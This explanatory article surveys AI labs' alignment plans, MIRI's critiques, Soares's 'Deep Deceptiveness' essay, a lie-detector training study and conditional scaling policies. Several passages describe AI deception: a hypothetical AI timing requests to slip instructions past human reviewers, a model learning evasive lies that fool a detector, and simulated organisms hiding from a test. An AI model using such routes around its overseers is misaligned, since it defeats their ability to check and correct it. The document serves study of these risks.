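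Anthropic argued that this kind of safety research requires a company to build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. It said that some of the worst problems might arise only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to prove it, which Anthropic expected to be possible only with large models.

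Anthropic acknowledged the danger of speeding up the technology it feared. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. The company began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Readers on LessWrong argued about this more than anything else in the document. One gave Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, even though an earlier release would probably have brought it a lot of investment. Another suspected that holding Claude back had made little difference, because people at OpenAI had heard how good it was. This reader guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that a demonstration of Claude had helped prompt ChatGPT's release. The first reader replied that OpenAI was still responsible for its own release.

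A longer criticism was that the parts of the portfolio work against each other. Scaling up quickly does little harm in the optimistic scenario but is reckless in the pessimistic one, so the company cannot assess its work on each scenario separately and add up the results. In a rough calculation, each scenario has a one-third chance, and frontier research raises the chance of a good outcome in the intermediate scenario by ten percentage points. If the competition Anthropic adds lowers the chance of stopping in time in the pessimistic scenario by more than ten points, its existence makes a good outcome less likely overall, leaving aside any effect in the optimistic scenario. Anthropic published no estimate of either effect.

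The same critic pointed out that Anthropic expected large models to surprise it. In one of the company's papers, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers had jumped from almost 0% to 80% after a slight increase in model size. Anthropic saw such jumps as a reason to work with large models, but the critic thought they were a reason to stop scaling and find out why GPT-4 could do things that GPT-3 could not, before building a model whose unexpected abilities might be dangerous. Another reader, returning to the discussion in 2026, called this a missed opportunity because the next jump in ability would probably be too vague to measure as neatly as arithmetic.

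In Anthropic's reply to a related question, an employee said that even jumps that look abrupt usually take place over roughly a tenfold increase in computing power, so researchers can expect some continuity. But the employee would not rule out extremely abrupt changes. If the jumps are that gradual, a company could test its model several times along the way and might notice warning signs. The employee did not say that Anthropic would do this, or what result would make it stop.

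Another commenter described a problem that can arise even if no one at Anthropic is careless. When several groups judge the same risky project, the most optimistic one goes ahead, and it may be the most optimistic only because it made a mistake. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. A company that sincerely worries about AI can still make this error, since the other four groups may be just as worried.

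Matuschak (2023), in *Anthropic*, quotes Habryka as worrying that the plan amounted to good people doing capabilities research so that they would have a say once AI became dangerous, and would then behave better than everyone else. He thought this might work but required a lot of trust in Anthropic's leaders, whose character he felt only slightly better able to judge than that of the people who had run FTX. A few months later, Anthropic announced that a trust with no financial stake in the company would gain control of a majority of its board. This makes the plan depend less on the executives, but outsiders also have to trust the trustees.

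### Whether Anthropic had answered MIRI

*Core views* does not mention MIRI or its challenge. Anthropic said it was writing because more people had become aware of progress in AI. Someone linked to the document under the February post, where readers had asked about the challenge, but the link does not show that the challenge prompted Anthropic to write it. ChatGPT had brought Anthropic a great deal of attention over the same three months.

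Anthropic took almost the opposite position from MIRI on planning. It wrote that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and described its own plans as short-term bets that it would change as it learned more. MIRI did not expect events to follow a plan either, but it wanted labs to write down their assumptions and contingencies. Anthropic stated its assumptions well but only outlined its contingencies. It described three possible worlds and an action for each, without saying what evidence would lead it to switch between them.

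The gap matters most in the pessimistic scenario, where Anthropic's job would be to persuade the world to stop. Anthropic did not say how it would do this, or whether it would stop first. It did promise to let an outside organization evaluate its models, and to commit publicly soon to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. That September it published the first such commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

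Anthropic also said little about what should happen after somebody builds an aligned AGI. One reader liked its strategy much more than Altman's statement from February but thought Altman had answered more questions about this, such as who would own an AGI and how the public would have a say. Others noticed that the document left out the work of Anthropic's policy team. Jack Clark, who led the team, said he had not found an elegant way to fit it into an already long document. He said the team taught policymakers how quickly AI was improving, pushed for better ways to measure its safety, and answered officials' questions, sometimes with information that did not favour Anthropic.

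Soares responded to the new documents on 21 March in *Deep Deceptiveness*. It describes a problem that he said he could not find in the plans from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind's alignment team. He called all three documents plans, although their writers had not always called them that.

### DeepMind's alignment team and its slides

Krakovna had presented the slides at a training programme for alignment researchers. DeepMind's alignment team wrote that the slides represented its own views, that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them, and that they were not a detailed or complete plan. The team changed the post's title because some readers had thought the post contained everything it had to say about an alignment plan, when it had only wanted to share something rather than nothing.

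This fits Soares's guess in December that DeepMind had not agreed on a plan as an organization. One of DeepMind's safety researchers had written in an earlier forum discussion that outsiders could talk about the agendas of particular people there, but that there was no single agenda. In the same discussion, a colleague estimated that the two alignment teams had the equivalent of 20 to 25 full-time staff, and said the alignment team was among the groups that saw a 10% to 50% chance of catastrophe.

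The team did not mention MIRI's challenge, but it responded to MIRI's arguments. As its members had in their August ratings, it rejected the need for a pivotal act, though it accepted that the period of acute danger had to end somehow. It agreed that an AI's capabilities might generalize further than its alignment, and that a system does not naturally accept correction. It disagreed with MIRI's claims that developers could not cooperate to slow down and that interpretability could not work.

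According to the slides, the team thought AGI would probably come from larger versions of existing models, trained with RLHF, with perhaps a few more fundamental discoveries. It expected the danger to come from a combination of *specification gaming* and *goal misgeneralization*. In specification gaming, a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, as when a cleaning robot hides the dirt. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere. For example, a system that has learned to obey whoever is in front of it would also obey a thief.

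Such a system might learn to plan ahead and seek power, most likely during RLHF, because that training makes models pursue goals more consistently. It would hide its intentions, and researchers would not notice because interpretability would be too hard. The people in charge might not understand the warning signs in time. Apart from its gradual beginning, this story is very similar to MIRI's.

The team planned to intervene during training. It imagined training as a path through a space of possible models, leading by default to a region of highly capable, misaligned ones. Researchers would look for a turning point, such as a moment when training rewarded deception, and push the process towards a safer region. They would act before training produced a misaligned superintelligence, so they would never have to control one.

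DeepMind's alignment team divided its work into *components*, which help to build an aligned model, and *enablers*, which help researchers notice when a model is becoming dangerous. The components include scalable oversight and rewarding good reasoning. The enablers include interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and attempts to predict sudden jumps. The team said it was using similar components to OpenAI but was less confident than OpenAI that they would work by default, so it relied more on enablers. It also made less use of AI to do alignment research, and mostly expected other people to build the tools for that.

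The team also listed its general hopes. It expected that in the most harmful cases the AI would know it was doing something people did not want, so researchers could look for that knowledge. It thought developers had large advantages over a model in training, since they choose its data, can inspect and change the model, and can restart training. It also thought that if a model learned to deceive their techniques, developers could show it to decision-makers as a demonstration.

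Several readers were grateful. One thought that parts of the plan were vague, because "mitigating goal misgeneralization" names a problem without solving it, but still considered the plan pretty good. Another wanted the team to debate Leike in public. In the sharpest exchange, about the developers' advantages, a reader pointed out that a misaligned model has to win only once. A commenter replied that the developers also have to win only once, if they can build an aligned system that ends the danger, but thought that both views were probably wrong. The commenter expected that there would be many AI systems that could overpower humanity together, but none that could do so alone.

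Another reader seems to have treated the team's hopes as assumptions the whole plan depended on. A team member, speaking personally, replied that most of them were clearly true and gave reasons for optimism. This reply is more convincing for some items than for others. For example, developers can certainly restart a training run, but that helps only if they notice that something has gone wrong, and the team's own catastrophe scenario begins with nobody noticing a problem.

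Rohin Shah, who led the alignment team, defended its standard of success in a podcast interview that June. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) reports that he rejected the common forum view that a safety technique helps only if it could contain a superintelligence. He expected AI systems to improve fairly continuously, perhaps very fast, with no single moment of sudden change. In that case, a technique that works for one more generation of models is valuable because it gives researchers time to find the next one. But if Soares was right about the sharp left turn, the technique would fail just when it became necessary.

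Shah also openly distinguished his team from the company. He thought a laboratory might well build a dangerous system with an inferior alignment method simply because it had not consulted the people who could have told it about a better and cheaper one. He expected to do most of his good by advising a laboratory, probably DeepMind, on which methods to use. Even with an excellent plan, his team would still have to persuade the company to follow it.

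### The three documents compared

MIRI's challenge implied that a plan should belong to the organization, state its assumptions, cover what happens if circumstances change, and describe concrete steps.

| | OpenAI, August 2022 | Anthropic, March 2023 | DeepMind's alignment team, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the organization | Yes, though only three researchers signed it | Yes | No, as the team itself stressed |
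| States its assumptions | Yes, with several ways they might fail | Yes, but without odds for the three scenarios | Yes, as an account of the danger and a list of hopes |
| Covers changes of circumstance | Hardly at all | A response to each scenario, but no test for telling which one is real | Only what to do with a model caught deceiving its developers |
| Describes concrete steps | Techniques with early results | Research areas, and a promise of safety commitments | Techniques and the teams working on them |

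All three documents are weakest on how the company would respond to a change in circumstances. The researchers could explain what they would try next, but none of the documents named a result that would make the company stop.

### Google DeepMind's paper of April 2025

Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain laboratory in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Two years later, 30 of its staff, including Shah, Krakovna and the co-founder Shane Legg, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of well over 100 pages. It is far more detailed than the 2023 slides and closer to what MIRI had asked for.

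"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes that developers will keep using roughly the present methods for the near future, that there is no reason for AI to stop improving at human level, and that very powerful systems are plausible by 2030. It allows that AI might speed up its own development. It also assumes approximate continuity, meaning no large sudden jumps in ability without a similar jump in computing power or research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI systems might do much of the research.

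Of the paper's assumptions, MIRI would reject continuity first. If progress is continuous, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models and fix them before the next. The paper had to state this assumption because it does not claim to offer a finished solution, and much of it describes research that has yet to happen.

DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. First, developers try to train an aligned model, using AI assistance to judge its work. Second, they treat the model as a potentially untrustworthy insider, restricting its access and monitoring its actions so that a training failure need not lead to disaster. This second line barely appeared in the documents of 2022 and 2023, and it partly answers the complaint that those plans had no fallback. It helps only as long as the monitors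 can understand and contain the model.

The paper covers deliberate misuse as well as misalignment. It sets aside honest mistakes by AI systems and structural risks, in which many people, companies and AI systems together cause harm that none of them intended. A race between companies is a structural risk, so the paper does not answer the critics who thought competition would ruin any technical plan. It also does not settle what Google should do with an aligned AGI.

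Clark found the genre bizarre. He imagined Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problems of its cars. When asked about it, Ford would say it could not rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, and would call this a long-term research challenge. The comparison also applies to Clark's own company, which had published a scenario in which the alignment problem cannot be solved.

Anthropic's researchers were also still publishing strategies in 2025. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from that year on the company's alignment blog, concentrates on catching and correcting misalignment in early AGI systems, even if nobody can solve alignment. The author compared this to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. Like the Google DeepMind paper, the essay assumes that developers will get more than one attempt.

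Outsiders were still trying to work out what Anthropic's leaders believed. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, online by April 2025, a forum writer guessed that the leaders thought aligning superintelligence was probably not that hard and preferred to make strong commitments only when confident they were the right ones. If the guess was correct, the company had moved away from the even spread of opinion that its employee described in 2023, but readers could not tell from *Core views* whether it had.

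The Google DeepMind paper came from a larger and more senior group than the slides and carried the company's name, but it describes a research approach without committing Google to follow it. In a discussion of the company's safety work, one commenter was fairly satisfied with the safety team's plan and research, but thought the bigger obstacle at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic was getting leadership to accept even moderately burdensome safety measures.

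## MIRI's objection to all three plans

In December 2022, Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking of explaining why they expected OpenAI's plan to fail. On 21 March 2023, Soares published *Deep Deceptiveness*, which he called a "fragment" of his reply. He said there was a lot more to say about why alignment is an especially tricky job to give to an AI, and pointed to a follow-up to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless* for some of the rest.

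Soares mentioned the documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind's alignment team as plans in which he could not find a certain problem, though he said he might have failed to recognize it. He did not go through their claims one by one. He wrote the essay after talking to alignment researchers at large laboratories, who seemed to him to be proposing to "just train AI to not be deceptive" and to think this had a decent chance of working. That proposal is cruder than anything in the three documents; Anthropic, for example, had already written that good behaviour in training would not distinguish an honest model from one pretending to be honest. The essay is therefore a better answer to those conversations than to the documents, although its main argument applies to both.

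### Deception as a fact about the world

Soares began with two obstacles that he thought people already knew about. Developers may lack the tools to spot the beginnings of deception in a model's reasoning, and so can penalize only the lies they see. Or they may have such tools but, as Yudkowsky had warned, teach the model to evade them by training against what the tools reveal. Soares thought a deeper obstacle would remain even if developers overcame both.

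He argued that deceptiveness is not a simple property of an AI's thoughts that training can remove. If misleading the operators would help an AI do its task, that is a fact about the AI's situation, and a system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find ways to exploit this one. Suppose a delivery firm deletes a forbidden road from its drivers' maps. The road still saves ten minutes, and a program that searches past journey times for fast routes may keep sending drivers down it without using its name.

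Soares illustrated this with a story he called fanciful and unlikely. An AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory run by people. The AI's developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that an internal mechanism cuts off any thought leading toward deception, including thoughts about the operators reviewing its work.

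1. The AI prepares its longest set of instructions so far and checks it for problems. It finds that unusually long instructions have led to sharply longer delays. The real cause is that people stop to read them and often reject them, but the AI cannot think about that, and its developers have kept the rejected cases out of its memory. Extrapolating from the delays it does remember, it calculates a chance of more than 1% that the laboratory will lock up for 200 years.

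2. The developers have also trained it not to tie up large resources by accident, so it looks for the kinds of instructions that cause delays. Novel instructions turn out to be worse than familiar ones, and the delays vary with the style of the operators' questions that day. The obvious next thought concerns the operators, and the mechanism cuts it off.

3. A part of the AI that monitors its progress registers that this line of thought has stalled. It tries a method that has worked on many other problems, which is to translate the problem into an abstract form and solve it there. It turns the laboratory into a network of points and weighted links, a format it also uses for strategy games. Some of the points stand for operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one tends to check the AI's work.

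4. A search through the network finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests and then submit the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way to slip its instructions past the reviewers. The mechanism against deception does not react, because it has never had to work on networks.

5. The AI translates the solution back into ordinary terms to find out what went wrong earlier. It discovers that there are certain subjects on which its thoughts fail to run normally, and starts to fix the fault.

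Every method the AI used in this story is harmless and useful on its own. Developers can train a model to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without doing much harm to its other work, but training it not to look at a stalled problem from a new angle would make it far less capable. They could add this trick to what the mechanism detects, but misleading the operators would still help the AI finish its task, and it might find another way to mislead them the next time it combines methods in a new way.

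Soares also thought the deception could arrive without warning even though training changes a model gradually. The AI might learn to translate problems through many small improvements on harmless tasks, and use the method to deceive only once it was fully developed. If so, researchers could not count on seeing the clumsy early attempts that the Anthropic employee who answered questions on LessWrong had hoped for. In a footnote, Soares described an extreme case in which the AI decides it is not smart enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. The first AI does not copy over its mechanism against deception, and the mechanism does not prevent this because leaving something out is not in itself deceptive.

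### How this differs from deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment, as usually described, requires a model that has a goal of its own and knows it is in training. Some researchers think this combination is unlikely. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton names four properties a model would need and argues that two of them, long-term goals and awareness of its own situation, are very unlikely to appear in the initial training on text. He also thinks the four are unlikely to develop later in a dangerous order.

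Even if Wheaton is right, his argument does little to address Soares's problem. The AI in the story is working on the task its developers gave it, not waiting for a chance to pursue something else. It never forms an intention to deceive, so an inspector who searched its reasoning for one would find nothing. Soares warned that he had not checked how his use of "deception" related to the term "deceptive alignment".

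A simulation from 2000 produced something similar without any reasoning. According to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying the evolution of simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to recognize the test environment, stop replicating there, and start again afterwards. Ofria tried making the test harder to recognize, but he eventually solved the problem by watching for the unwanted behaviour itself and shutting it down when it began.

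The organisms had no concept of a test or of Ofria, so the deception came entirely from the difference between what he measured and what he wanted. His solution is less encouraging for AI, because he could safely let the unwanted behaviour begin, whereas MIRI's argument is about failures that would kill everyone.

### Replies to Soares

Soares did not consider the problem impossible, and he saw two possible remedies. The first was to build an AI whose aims deception would not serve, so that it would decide against deceiving its operators however carefully it considered the option. The second was to keep the AI from ever combining its abilities in a way that reveals the advantages of deception. He thought the laboratory researchers were attempting the second, and that it required them to understand the AI's workings far better than they expected. They would probably have to approve the subjects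 it could think about, and have many people review every new combination of methods that suddenly raised its expected chance of success.

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's nonprofit, commented on a draft that he thought most people who wanted to train AI to be honest meant something better than penalizing lies, such as training it to report its own reasoning faithfully. Soares replied that Xu was more optimistic than he was about what laboratories would do. Soares also expected training for faithful reporting to fail in a similar way, because an AI may understand its own reasoning but not care about reporting it.

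Xu also asked why the AI's nearest way around the barrier would be a search through an abstract network instead of something far more mundane. Soares called this a fine question but did not settle it. The answer matters because his pessimism depends on the first successful workaround being sophisticated. A mundane one would probably turn up early, in a weak system whose developers could see it and learn from it.

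In another objection, a commenter under the essay argued that Soares's AI was bound to put biology ahead of honesty, because it applied all its intelligence to biology and none to being honest. If it wanted just as strongly to be honest, it would look for loopholes in order to close them. A second commenter compared such an AI to people who run a business and believe there are rules they must not break. Someone suggests describing the business as an abstract network, searching it for profitable paths, and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search recommends. A colleague sees that this is a way of getting round the rules and refuses to do it without some way to check what the contractors will be asked to do.

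A third commenter doubted that training could produce an AI like that. Designing a protein is a definite goal, whereas avoiding deception means avoiding a huge and irregular category of actions. Penalties would therefore give the AI a set of reflexes, and once it could reflect on them, it would probably treat them as obstacles. The first commenter did not think this was inevitable and offered a small counterexample, an agent that tries to maximize

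log(A) + log(B)

where A can stand for progress on its task and B for honesty. If the agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them, it does best by giving half to each. It will never sacrifice honesty completely, because log(B) falls without limit as B approaches zero. So an agent can have two conflicting aims without one of them driving out the other. The formula says nothing about how to train such an agent, though, and the commenter conceded that penalizing an AI for deception also penalizes it for getting caught.

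The commenters had in effect described Soares's first remedy, so they disagreed with him mainly about how hard it would be to achieve. Soares bases his confidence on the claim that an AI whose thoughts are organized differently from those in the story will have some other vulnerability. He is probably right, but the danger depends on how often a system runs into one. If each new combination of methods has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting round the barrier, the risk is 1% after 100 new combinations and 63% after 10,000. Nobody can learn from a made-up story what the real rate is, or whether better training would lower it.

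### Training against a lie detector

Researchers have begun to test simpler versions of the problem. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that when developers include a lie detector in a model's training, the model can learn either to be honest or to evade the detector. The detector scores how likely each of the model's answers is to be a lie, and the score influences which answers the training favours.

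The researchers also wrote a deceptive answer by hand that imitated the language of truthful answers, and the detector gave it a score of only 0.07. A model trained by reinforcement learning had shifted toward similar answers. Some of its false answers used evasive language or partial truths, and these scored substantially lower than plain lies, though by varying amounts.

To see how training can have this effect, suppose a model gains one point for a lie the detector misses, loses one point for a lie it catches, and gets nothing for an honest answer. If the detector catches 90% of plain lies, the model loses an average of 0.8 points per plain lie. If the detector catches only 10% of carefully worded lies, the model gains an average of 0.8 points for each of those. A model that tries both kinds will learn to word its lies carefully. If the detector catches most lies of both kinds, the model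 does best by telling the truth.

According to the study, this kind of training is safest with a highly accurate detector and a strong penalty for moving far from an honest reference model. Both conditions are useful guidance for present-day systems, but the second is harder to meet in the case that worries MIRI, because developers who already had an honest model that was capable enough would have solved much of the problem.

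The experiment supports the older worry that training against a detector can hide deception instead of removing it. It is weaker evidence for Soares's deeper claim, because the model learned to evade the detector when training rewarded evasion, whereas the AI in his story gets around the barrier with a method it learned for other purposes. To test his claim, researchers would have to train a model not to deceive in one setting, teach it general methods on unrelated problems, and then see whether it used those methods to mislead people in a setting where it had not been rewarded for doing so.

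### Karnofsky and the imitation researcher

All three plans involved AI systems helping with alignment research, and OpenAI's depended on it. Soares had been arguing with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, about whether this could be safe. The argument began in late 2022, when Soares commented on a draft essay by Karnofsky. Soares later posted those comments as *Truth and Advantage* and noted that they overlapped with "Deep Deceptiveness". A long exchange of messages followed, and Karnofsky (2023) summarized it with Soares's help in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*.

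They agreed that an AI is dangerous if it is powerful enough to overcome humanity, pursues *convergent instrumental subgoals*, and does not reliably avoid obviously unintended and dangerous actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. Convergent instrumental subgoals are aims that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. They also agreed that an AI would probably meet the last two conditions if developers pushed it to do increasingly creative things that people cannot do, and trained it mainly on results. Such training would favour the subgoals and teach the AI to avoid only the dangerous actions that its overseers could catch.

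Karnofsky therefore proposed a much gentler method, which he chose for simplicity rather than realism. Developers would build a model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and learning to predict text would be enough to make it able to do the work of a top alignment researcher. They would then use a very small amount of reinforcement learning, around ten episodes, to make it act exactly as one particular researcher would. Both men thought that a fully faithful imitation would be safe. Karnofsky thought that if the method had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, the world might get lucky with more realistic methods. If the chance was 10% or less, he thought developers would need a major advance, for example in interpretability.

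Soares expected this method to fail too. The model first learns easy patterns in the work of the researcher, called Alice in the summary. For example, when she finishes examining one neuron in a network, she goes on to the next. Once she has examined them all, she has to work out how they fit together, and the model has no earlier example of what she will do. To predict her, it has to learn the habits she relies on, such as reconsidering her goal, removing obstacles and gaining knowledge that might be useful later. Without them it will only act aimlessly, perhaps examining the first neuron again. Soares thought these habits would make the model dangerous once it used them for goals of its own.

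He also thought the model would learn Alice's restraint much more slowly than her ambition. Her behaviour provides many examples of purposeful work but little evidence of what she would do if she could take over the world. She doesn't murder people for their money, but neither would a sensible person who secretly planned to conquer the world, so a model could predict her behaviour correctly while being wrong about her values. Failing to gain resources also gives a model evidence it can use to improve, but nothing comparable corrects a model whose restraint is slightly wrong.

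Karnofsky and Soares disagreed about whether good research requires this kind of thinking. Karnofsky believed that an AI could be "dumb in many ways", reflect little on its aims, and still produce alignment research of any quality. Soares thought that important research takes people beyond their existing concepts, and that an AI which keeps asking what it is trying to achieve may change its answer. He did not mean that it would have to rewrite its own code. Karnofsky also thought that a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid egregious acts, though he considered this disagreement less important. If he came to share Soares's view of research, he would also be much less confident that such training would work.

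Soares was about 85% confident in his position. He said his confidence came from playing an imaginary game in which an opponent names training data that would have corrected the AI's flaw, and Soares names another flaw that the data would have missed. Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident if he thought about it in much more detail, but he did not trust Soares to have thought about it as well as Soares believed. Karnofsky had also discussed related questions with several machine learning researchers, including Christiano, and thought they understood the intuition and rejected it. Still, he found the argument plausible, and it was new to him.

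Both men relied largely on their own sense of how creative work happens, which differs among researchers and is weak evidence about machines. In a comment on Karnofsky's summary, one reader wrote that Soares sees progress as limited mainly by how quickly people notice and abandon their wrong ideas. The reader thought the slow part was finding correct ideas among an enormous number of possibilities. An AI that speeds up such a search may need less of the reflection that worries Soares. The reader still considered Karnofsky's training method "pretty doomed" because it could fail in so many ways.

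A later review of the discussion found that neither side had a decisive case. The reviewer mainly criticized Karnofsky for seeming to depend on the imitation being poor. An accurate imitation of a person is not necessarily safe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power, and a bad imitation may be useless for research. There may be no level of accuracy in between that is both safe and useful. The reviewer also questioned whether a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough, since the success of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had made this kind of training look much more important. If so, developers have moved from the gentle method the two men disagreed about to the results-based training both considered dangerous.

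### What would change their minds

Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if an AI was the main contributor to a really useful piece of alignment research and everyone was still alive. Developers would have to use methods much like those of early 2023, and the AI would still have to seem silly in important ways and show few signs of reflecting on its goals. The research would have to reach roughly the 20th percentile of a list of existing work, which included several of Anthropic's interpretability papers. The AI would also have to show that it could wrestle with the problem and go beyond the current frontier, so a paper produced by some odd trick would not count. Karnofsky did not claim that many such papers would be enough to solve alignment.

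Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if AI were fairly often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but had produced nothing comparable on alignment.

Soares agreed that clear signals of this kind were possible, but he was less hopeful of getting one. People had often been excited about alignment research that he considered obviously hopeless, so he and Karnofsky might disagree about whether an AI had passed. Karnofsky also thought that if an AI wrote papers that impressed him but not Soares, each of them would conclude that events had supported his own view, or at least had not counted against it.

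## From alignment plans to conditional safety policies

On 22 March 2023, the day after Soares published "Deep Deceptiveness", the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium. In April, the forum post *Request to AGI organizations* noted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had apparently not responded to either. It asked them to decide what they thought about a pause, write it down and announce it.

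The new request took much the same form as MIRI's December challenge, but it was about when a company would stop building AGI rather than how it would make AGI safe. Conditional answers were meant to help companies coordinate. For example, one laboratory might support a pause on certain terms, and another might offer to pause if a third did. A company with good reasons not to answer could say so.

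Seven DeepMind researchers and engineers had signed the open letter, but nobody from Anthropic and probably nobody from OpenAI had. In the comments on *Request to AGI organizations*, one signatory admitted that they wanted governments to start thinking about regulation and might not have signed if they had expected the letter to cause an actual pause. Another commenter suspected that antitrust law was keeping the companies quiet, since regulators had once raided clothing firms for discussing a joint slowdown of fashion cycles.

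A third commenter thought the request might backfire, because companies would write something to reassure their investors and then feel bound by it. This commenter preferred the narrower question of when a company would stop on its own, with its rivals still racing, because its work had become too dangerous. The commenter argued that any company that took extinction seriously should have some idea of which model would be unsafe to release and which would be unsafe even to train. Anthropic published an answer five months later.

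### How a conditional safety policy works

A *conditional safety policy* is a developer's public statement of which safeguards it will apply once its models reach given capabilities. Christiano developed the idea with ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes the group's definition, under which a developer specifies what level of ability it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. The post adds that "claims it can handle" would be more accurate.

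Anthropic (2023) put the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect on 19 September. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its own Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether an AI can gather resources and copy itself without human help. The second threshold works like this:

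1. Anthropic tests the model every three months and whenever its *effective compute* has grown fourfold. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods.
2. If the model passes the 50% mark and the level 3 safeguards are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues.
3. If they are not ready, Anthropic stops training and investigates whether the test was too cautious. If it was, staff write a better one.
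4. If the model really is close to level 3, training resumes only after the safeguards are in place.
5. If the model is already past level 3, Anthropic locks access to it, and senior staff decide whether to delete it.

The safeguards include security strong enough that criminals are unlikely to steal the model and a state could steal it only at significant expense. The model can be released only after world-class experts have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

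Anthropic designed the tests to trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be of real concern. A model that falls just short of triggering a test is tested again at about four times that compute, still below the level of concern. But this margin protects Anthropic only if abilities rise fairly smoothly with effective compute. If they jump, as Soares expected them to at the sharp left turn, a model could go from harmless to dangerous before anyone tests it again.

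Unlike an alignment plan, a conditional safety policy does not have to explain how to align a model. A company can follow one without knowing how, as long as it stops when its safeguards are no longer adequate. Anthropic did not think a level 3 model could escape by itself, so the safeguards for that level were mostly meant to stop thieves and malicious users. Alignment would matter more at level 4, which Anthropic promised to define before training past the level 3 threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic warned that level 4 might require methods nobody had yet invented, such as using interpretability to show that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically.

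The policy therefore specified a result that would make the company stop, which "Core Views on AI Safety" had not done. It postponed answering the question MIRI had asked in December. It also allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe.

### Soares grades the companies

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the pledge to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's policy. Soares, with help from Matthew Gray, assessed the replies on 31 October in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). They left out Inflection, a late addition to the list of companies.

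Soares first asked whether each policy was minimally adequate, meaning that it did not impose huge and unnecessary risks on civilization. He gave all six companies an F, though some got "a much higher F grade than others". He also asked whether each company at least paid lip service to the right priorities, a far lower standard. Anthropic and OpenAI met it, and Microsoft came close.

He preferred Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's mainly because it seemed to take level 4 more seriously, but he conceded that he might have missed something in OpenAI's. He dismissed DeepMind's as corporate platitudes and at first ranked it below Microsoft's. He changed his mind after Gray pointed out that DeepMind had mentioned an AI helping someone make a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes. Gray himself criticized DeepMind's account of monitoring AlphaFold, its protein-structure system. The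 company described using logs to tally benefits to researchers but did not mention looking for people designing harmful proteins.

| Reviewer | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Soares | Anthropic, OpenAI; well behind them DeepMind, Microsoft; then Amazon; then Meta |
| Gray | OpenAI and Anthropic about equal; then DeepMind; then Microsoft, Amazon; then Meta |
| Leverhulme Centre, as summarized by Gray | Anthropic; then DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI about equal; then Amazon; then Meta |

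The third ranking comes from *AI Safety Policies*, by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. *AI Safety Policies* gave Anthropic 82% and DeepMind 75%, but it checked only whether the companies had done what the government asked, so Anthropic's score does not contradict Soares's F. Gray doubted that anyone could learn much from the documents alone. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported security bugs and another offered $20,000, and he could not say whether that mattered. He wanted to look at what the companies had done in the past.

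Gray still valued predictions that could turn out wrong, which MIRI had asked for in December. He thought OpenAI's goal of solving the alignment of superintelligence within four years was wildly unrealistic, but he appreciated that OpenAI had made such a prediction and wanted other companies to do the same.

Soares objected mainly that the most careful companies planned, by default, to keep building stronger systems and gave vague conditions for stopping. He wanted a developer to promise not to go further unless it really needed to, and to list what would show that need. He called the companies' conditions a useful first step towards not advancing at all.

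He thought it was more important for governments to limit computing power, track AI chips and stop the development of better ones than to collect policies. He also wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes, so that nobody has to rely on the company's own estimate. In principle, the company would then pay a kind of insurance premium to the people it endangers. He thought governments also needed a plan for when the leading laboratories say they cannot safely continue and smaller groups are close behind.

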